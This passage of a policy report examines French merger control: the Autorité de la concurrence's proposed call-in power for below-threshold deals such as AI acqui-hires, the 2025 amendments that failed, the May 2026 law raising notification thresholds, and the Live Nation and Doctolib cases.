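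A minority investor may still control a company if it can veto strategic decisions or appoint senior managers. The Autorité de la concurrence also considers exclusive contracts and whether the investor is the only shareholder active in the industry. In 1991 its predecessor found that Gillette's convertible bonds and commercial agreements gave it decisive influence over the owner of the Wilkinson brand, even though Gillette held no voting rights. The Autorité suggested that exclusive cloud contracts could likewise contribute to an investor's decisive influence over an AI start-up.

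Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how uncertain it can be whether an investment counts as a merger. In a speech after the Illumina/Grail ruling, the European Commission (2024) said the investments did not justify merger review as long as OpenAI stayed independent and free to enter other partnerships. The German authority had concluded in 2023 that Microsoft's influence amounted to a merger under German law, which defines mergers more broadly than EU law, but it did not take the case because the link with Germany was too weak. The territorial criterion could therefore exclude an AI partnership from French review even if the investor had control.

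The Autorité must also find out that control exists, which can be hard because the terms of these partnerships are often confidential. Its 2024 proposal on transparency would help only in part, because a gatekeeper would disclose its minority stakes only when reporting a merger. The Autorité also mentioned a stricter option, which was to amend the Digital Markets Act so that the Commission would always be told of such stakes. The amendment could follow a plan that the Commission proposed in 2014 and later shelved. That plan would have covered stakes of about 20 per cent in a competitor, supplier or customer, and stakes above 5 per cent that came with extra rights, such as a board seat or access to sensitive information.

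The Autorité could still examine a minority stake indirectly, by calling in a related acquisition. In 2022 it was reviewing the Inovie group's purchase of a medical laboratory company in the French Caribbean. Inovie also planned to buy a non-controlling stake in the company's only private competitor there. The Autorité took both deals into account, and Inovie promised not to invest in the competitor for ten years. Similarly, if a technology company bought one AI start-up and took a small stake in that start-up's rival, the Autorité could call in the purchase and examine both together. A stake on its own would be subject only to after-the-fact review.

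Under the Commission's reasoning in Microsoft/Inflection, an acqui-hire with a licence is a concentration only if the buyer obtains what it needs to take over the start-up's place in the market. Hiring one executive would not normally be enough, nor would hiring a team if the remaining staff kept running the start-up as a competitor. The French definition of control follows the EU one, so the Autorité could adopt the same reasoning. But no EU court tested that reasoning, because the referrals were withdrawn, and a company could try to avoid review by leaving a working business behind.

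If the Autorité did establish that there was a concentration, a call-in power would be particularly useful, because the civil action it described in 2024 offers little protection when the start-up agrees to the deal. Inflection, for example, had reportedly waived its claims. The turnover floor would raise the same difficulty as with Run:ai, and the Autorité would also have to decide which sales belonged to the transferred business.

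Timing could be a greater obstacle. The Commission did not conclude that the Inflection deal qualified for referral until July 2024, more than three months after Microsoft announced it. If the two-month limit that France Digitale requested had run from the announcement, it would have expired by then, whereas a six-month limit would have left time to act. A national authority might move faster, since it could call in a deal on suspicion and investigate afterwards. It would have good reason to hurry, because it could hardly order employees back to their old company once they had settled into new jobs.

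## How far has the proposal got in law, and what happens to small deals meanwhile?

The call-in power has not become law. Deputies tried and failed twice in 2025 to add a version of it to a government bill on economic simplification. In 2026 Parliament used the same bill to raise the notification thresholds, so companies now have to notify fewer deals than when the Autorité opened its consultation.

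### Two amendments in 2025

The bill reached the Senate in April 2024, but the dissolution of the Assemblée nationale that June and the changes of government that followed delayed it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). In March 2025 a special committee of deputies was examining it. The Autorité's consultation had closed by then, but the results were not yet out.

Taupiac, Naegelen and Warsmann (2025), in *Amendement n° CS744*, proposed adding one sentence to Article L. 430-2. It would have allowed the ordinary merger procedure to apply to any concentration liable to harm normal competition "in strategic and innovative sectors", whatever the companies' turnover. The deputies cited the Illumina/Grail ruling and the Autorité's consultation as their reasons. The committee rejected the amendment, even though Naegelen was one of the bill's two rapporteurs, the members who steer a text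 through the chamber.

Two weeks later, on 3 April, twelve deputies tried again with a narrower text for the full chamber. *Amendement n° 491* (Taupiac, Bruneau and colleagues, 2025) limited the power to "predatory acquisitions", defined as purchases in which a dominant or "structuring" company acquires an innovative or strategic one to harm normal competition. The deputies' examples were Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze in 2013 and Illumina's purchase of Grail, which they wrongly described as a French start-up based in California.

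In a five-minute sitting on 8 April, the special committee went through the amendments for the full chamber. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 11* (2025) lists those the committee accepted, and No. 491 is not among them. The committee opposed all the others that it had not already examined, but its opinion did not bind the chamber. The clause did not become law, though it is unclear whether deputies voted it down or never reached a vote, because the published amendment shows no result for the chamber.

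The deputies' two amendments addressed only one of the four criteria that the Autorité announced on 10 April, the risk to competition. They had no turnover floor, no required link to France and no time limit. The Autorité had not yet published its criteria when the deputies wrote their texts, but its January paper had already proposed a floor based on French turnover and a limited period for acting after completion.

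Under CS744, a company buying a software or medical firm of any size could have faced a review years later, the outcome France Digitale and the law firms feared most. No. 491 was more precise but would have been hard to use. The Autorité would have had to show that the buyer was dominant or "structuring", a word the amendment did not define, and that it meant to harm competition. An authority rarely has evidence of a buyer's motives before it opens an investigation. Merger control normally avoids this problem because it is based on a deal's likely effect on the market, whatever the buyer intended. Both texts would have left out most purchases of local clinics or veterinary practices.

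### The law of May 2026

Deputies disagreed about the thresholds too. *Amendement n° CS1165* (Alloncle and Michoux, 2025) would have raised the general thresholds to 300 million euros worldwide and 100 million in France, higher than the government wanted, but the committee rejected it. *Amendement n° 2110* (Maurel, Rimane and colleagues, 2025), from a group of left-wing deputies, would have set them at 200 and 65 million, but nobody moved it in the chamber.

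A joint committee of both houses met on 20 January 2026 to settle their remaining differences over the bill (Sénat, 2026). The National Assembly adopted the bill on 14 April and the Senate the next day. The Constitutional Council reviewed it on 21 May, and Law 2026-403 of 26 May appeared in the official journal on 27 May, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Get set for increased French merger control thresholds* (2026).

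Article 8 of the bill became Article 24 of the law. The article's full text, which the Autorité reproduces in its guidance for companies, replaces four figures in Article L. 430-2 and sets the date the change takes effect, but does not include a call-in power.

| Threshold | Before 1 September 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| General: combined worldwide turnover | €150 million | €250 million |
| General: turnover in France of at least two companies | €50 million | €80 million |
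| Retail: combined worldwide turnover | €75 million | €100 million |
| Retail: retail turnover in France of at least two companies | €15 million | €20 million |

The Autorité de la concurrence had asked for the increase, arguing mainly that the general thresholds had not changed since 2004. By December 2023, prices had risen by nearly 40 per cent and French GDP had grown by 65 per cent before adjusting for inflation. More and more ordinary companies therefore crossed the thresholds, and notifications rose by 59 per cent between 2010 and 2025. The Autorité was spending a growing share of its time on deals that posed no problem.

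HSF Kramer counts a record 328 notifications in 2025, of which the Autorité cleared 94 per cent unconditionally after a first-phase review. The new general thresholds are 60 to 67 per cent higher than the old ones, a rise roughly in line with nominal GDP growth and well above inflation, while the retail thresholds rose by only a third.

The Autorité expects notifications to fall by 20 to 30 per cent, or between 65 and 100 a year at the 2025 level. If the new thresholds had applied from 2018 to 2022, about 800 companies, many of them small or medium-sized, would not have had to notify. HSF Kramer cites an estimate of 378 fewer deals over the same five years. Most of these deals were probably harmless, given how many the Autorité clears without conditions. But neither estimate shows how many were problematic, which is what matters for the call-in power.

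The Autorité presented the higher thresholds and the call-in power as complementary. In April 2026 it said that higher thresholds would free staff to examine the most problematic mergers, including predatory acquisitions, and that it was still working on a "targeted" call-in power for deals below the new thresholds. Parliament has enacted the higher thresholds, which reduce the Autorité's workload and reach, but not the call-in power, which would restore some of that reach.

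### The position in December 2026

In June 2026, HSF Kramer wrote that nobody had introduced a legislative proposal for the power and that the timetable remained unclear. A legal briefing on Mondaq reached the same conclusion and said the timing would depend on the political agenda. In May, A&O Shearman had expected a proposal to reach Parliament in the following months, but thought the power was unlikely to take effect until after the 2027 presidential election.

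By early December there was still no public sign of a bill, or of a government commitment to introduce one. Delaunay and Portmann referred in October to an "extension" of the call-in power, but they named no law. On 30 September the Autorité had announced that it could no longer review a concert-hall purchase under merger control because of the new thresholds. It would hardly have dropped the case for that reason if it had just gained the power to call in such deals.

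At the round table that Delaunay and Portmann introduced, Alexia Delahousse, head of legal affairs at the French financial company Qonto, said the firm was glad to be below the thresholds because it could make acquisitions fairly quickly. Qonto hopes to become a European champion partly by buying other businesses, so a call-in power could affect it as a buyer as well as a possible target.

Parliament changed Article L. 430-2 again in November, this time to bring more deals under review. A law on the cost of living in the overseas territories lowered the retail thresholds there with effect from 30 November, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Un plus grand nombre d’opérations de concentration dans le commerce de détail* (2026). The law had no transitional period, so the Autorité asked companies that had signed but not completed affected deals to come forward.

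The Autorité's own staff have not always treated new powers as the priority. On 5 May 2026 Umberto Berkani, its head of investigations, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. The rapporteur asked whether the law, its application or corporate lobbying was holding the Autorité back. Berkani replied that the French and European legal tools already seemed "solid" to him and that the main difficulty was now resources, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026). The Autorité had lost five full-time-equivalent posts in two years and had little more than 120 people in its investigation services. His deputy, Julien Neto, added that the Autorité could already tackle predatory acquisitions, either through merger control or afterwards under antitrust law.

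At the end, the chair asked which three changes to the law the inquiry should recommend, and Berkani did not mention the call-in power. Opponents of the power could fairly quote this exchange, but it doesn't show that the Autorité had changed its mind. Berkani was talking about digital markets in general, especially the EU's new rules for large platforms, and less than three weeks earlier the Autorité had repeated that it was working on the power.

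Berkani's remarks about staff are more awkward for the proposal. The Digital Markets Act gave the Autorité investigative powers but no extra people, so he said it merely passes relevant information to the Commission. The Autorité could also lack the staff to make full use of a call-in power. The higher thresholds will save some work, but mostly on simple cases, and the deals worth calling in would be difficult.

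Companies could also find it harder to get guidance. The Autorité de la concurrence warned in *Modalités d’application de l’article 24 de la loi n° 2026-403* (2026) that it could not answer every request for a comfort letter confirming that a deal escaped review under the new thresholds, though it made an exception for questions about how to calculate turnover. The quick written opinions on competition that APDC wants under a call-in power would be harder to produce than a check of turnover.

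### Live Nation and Plénitude Arena

The concert-hall case shows what the higher thresholds can let through. Live Nation, an American group, promotes artists, organises concerts and festivals such as Lollapalooza Paris, and sells tickets through Ticketmaster. It agreed to buy Plénitude Arena, formerly Paris La Défense Arena, which is Europe's largest indoor venue and holds up to 40,000 people. Live Nation notified the deal on 23 June 2026, after several months of discussions with the Autorité.

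Investigators asked the companies and others in the industry whether the purchase might strengthen Live Nation's market power in France, and whether Live Nation might close the arena to rival promoters or make access harder for them. The investigators had not ruled out harm when Live Nation withdrew its notification, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Acquisition de Plénitude Arena par Live Nation* (2026). The deal was below the new French turnover threshold, so Live Nation did not have to notify it again.

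Live Nation was entitled to withdraw its case. The old thresholds still applied to deals notified before 1 September, including this one, but the Autorité's guidance let a company withdraw a pending case if it planned to complete the deal after that date. A company that expected difficulties had a strong reason to withdraw, though one with an easy case might well have waited for clearance.

The Autorité had not found that the purchase would harm competition, and a full review might have ended in approval, perhaps with a promise to keep the arena open to rival promoters. But the deal answers part of the complaint that the Autorité could not name a worrying merger that it lacked the power to review. It also looks like a good candidate for a call-in, because the arena is in France, the purchase is public, the risk is specific, and the Autorité had already done much of the work.

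Live Nation's Plénitude Arena deal is also very different from those that dominated the debate, because the arena is not a start-up and nobody suggests that Live Nation wants to shut it. Neither of the 2025 amendments would clearly have covered the deal. A concert hall is not obviously "innovative", though the largest one in Europe might have counted as "strategic". A call-in power confined to young technology companies would miss cases of this kind, which the higher thresholds have made more likely.

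### Review after the fact

The Autorité said it would remain vigilant about mergers below the thresholds, which in practice means using the rules on cartels and abuse of dominance. According to the introduction to *Il faut trouver le bon équilibre entre concurrence et compétitivité*, Option Finance's interview with the Autorité's president, Benoît Cœuré, companies are no longer safe from later checks even though the thresholds have risen.

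The legal basis is the *Towercast* judgment of March 2023, which lets authorities treat a completed merger as an abuse of dominance. To use it, an authority must first define a market and show that the buyer dominates it. Berkani told the inquiry that this takes a long time because investigators have to calculate market shares and check that customers have no real substitutes before they analyse the conduct. If three companies share 80 per cent of a market, he said, it becomes difficult to prove that any one of them is dominant.

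The Autorité first punished a below-threshold merger in this way in November 2025. Doctolib, a French company that lets patients book medical appointments online, had bought its rival MonDocteur in 2018. The lawyer Ninane (2025) explains in *French Competition Authority—for The First Time—sanctions Below-threshold Deal* that Doctolib already dominated the market and, in the Autorité's view, bought its main competitor with "the sole aim" of eliminating competition and shutting others out.

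The evidence was unusually strong. Investigators had seized internal documents in dawn raids. According to one of these, the value of the deal lay in MonDocteur's "disappearance as a competitor". Doctolib called MonDocteur its "competitor #1". The Autorité also found that the purchase had brought Doctolib 10,000 health professionals and a lasting increase in market share. Doctolib then raised its prices by more than it had first planned, without losing customers or growing more slowly.

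The total fine was about 4.7 million euros, but only 50,000 euros was for the acquisition. The other 4.615 million was for two other practices. Doctolib's contracts had prohibited or discouraged health professionals from using competing services, and professionals who wanted its video consultation tool also had to pay for its booking service. The Autorité kept the fine for the acquisition symbolic because the law was new and the deal predated *Towercast*. Doctolib said it planned to appeal, so the decision may not be final.

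A fine of 50,000 euros is too small to be a deterrent, but a company that completed its deal after March 2023 could not rely on the same excuse. The delay is a larger weakness, because MonDocteur had stopped being an independent competitor seven years before the Autorité ruled, and a fine cannot restore that competition. The Autorité can in principle order a company to undo a dominant position, but Berkani said that the standard of proof is extremely high.

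Because of *Doctolib*, the Autorité can now answer APDC's complaint by naming a harmful deal that escaped review, unless the decision is overturned on appeal. France Digitale requested a floor of 5 billion euros in worldwide turnover for the call-in power, which would have excluded this deal because the buyer was a young French company, not a global technology group.

Where no company is dominant, the Autorité can try to treat a merger as an anticompetitive agreement. This is more controversial, because the Court of Justice did not expressly decide in *Towercast* whether authorities may do so. The Autorité examined the possibility in decision 24-D-05 of May 2024, when it considered whether asset swaps between rendering companies, which process animal carcasses, were a way of dividing up the market. It found too little evidence of an anticompetitive purpose and dismissed the case.

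Prior review would have been easier for the Autorité in both cases, because it would have had to show only that the deal was likely to harm competition significantly, without proving dominance or an unlawful agreement. It could also have required changes before the businesses combined. But it would have had to rely on a forecast. In 2018 nobody could have known for certain how Doctolib's prices would develop, and a cautious authority might have blocked a harmless merger. After-the-fact review lets the Autorité see what actually happened, and the many companies whose deals are harmless don't have to file anything.

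After-the-fact review is less convenient for a company with a doubtful deal, which has to live with the risk of a challenge for years. Ninane advises companies with high market shares to take legal advice before they buy a rival, and to be careful about what they write in internal documents. Such care could make after-the-fact review less effective, since companies may leave less written evidence than Doctolib did.

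The antitrust rules can sometimes stop a deal early. In Belgium, the competition authority opened investigations into the telecoms company Proximus's purchase of edpnet and a planned merger between two flour producers, and the companies gave up both deals before the authority had finished investigating. In November 2025, it began investigating Live Nation's takeover of the Pukkelpop music festival at the request of the economy minister.

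The Autorité could try something similar with Plénitude Arena, but it would have to show that Live Nation dominates a market in France or find an anticompetitive agreement. It did not have to prove either in the merger review it abandoned in September.
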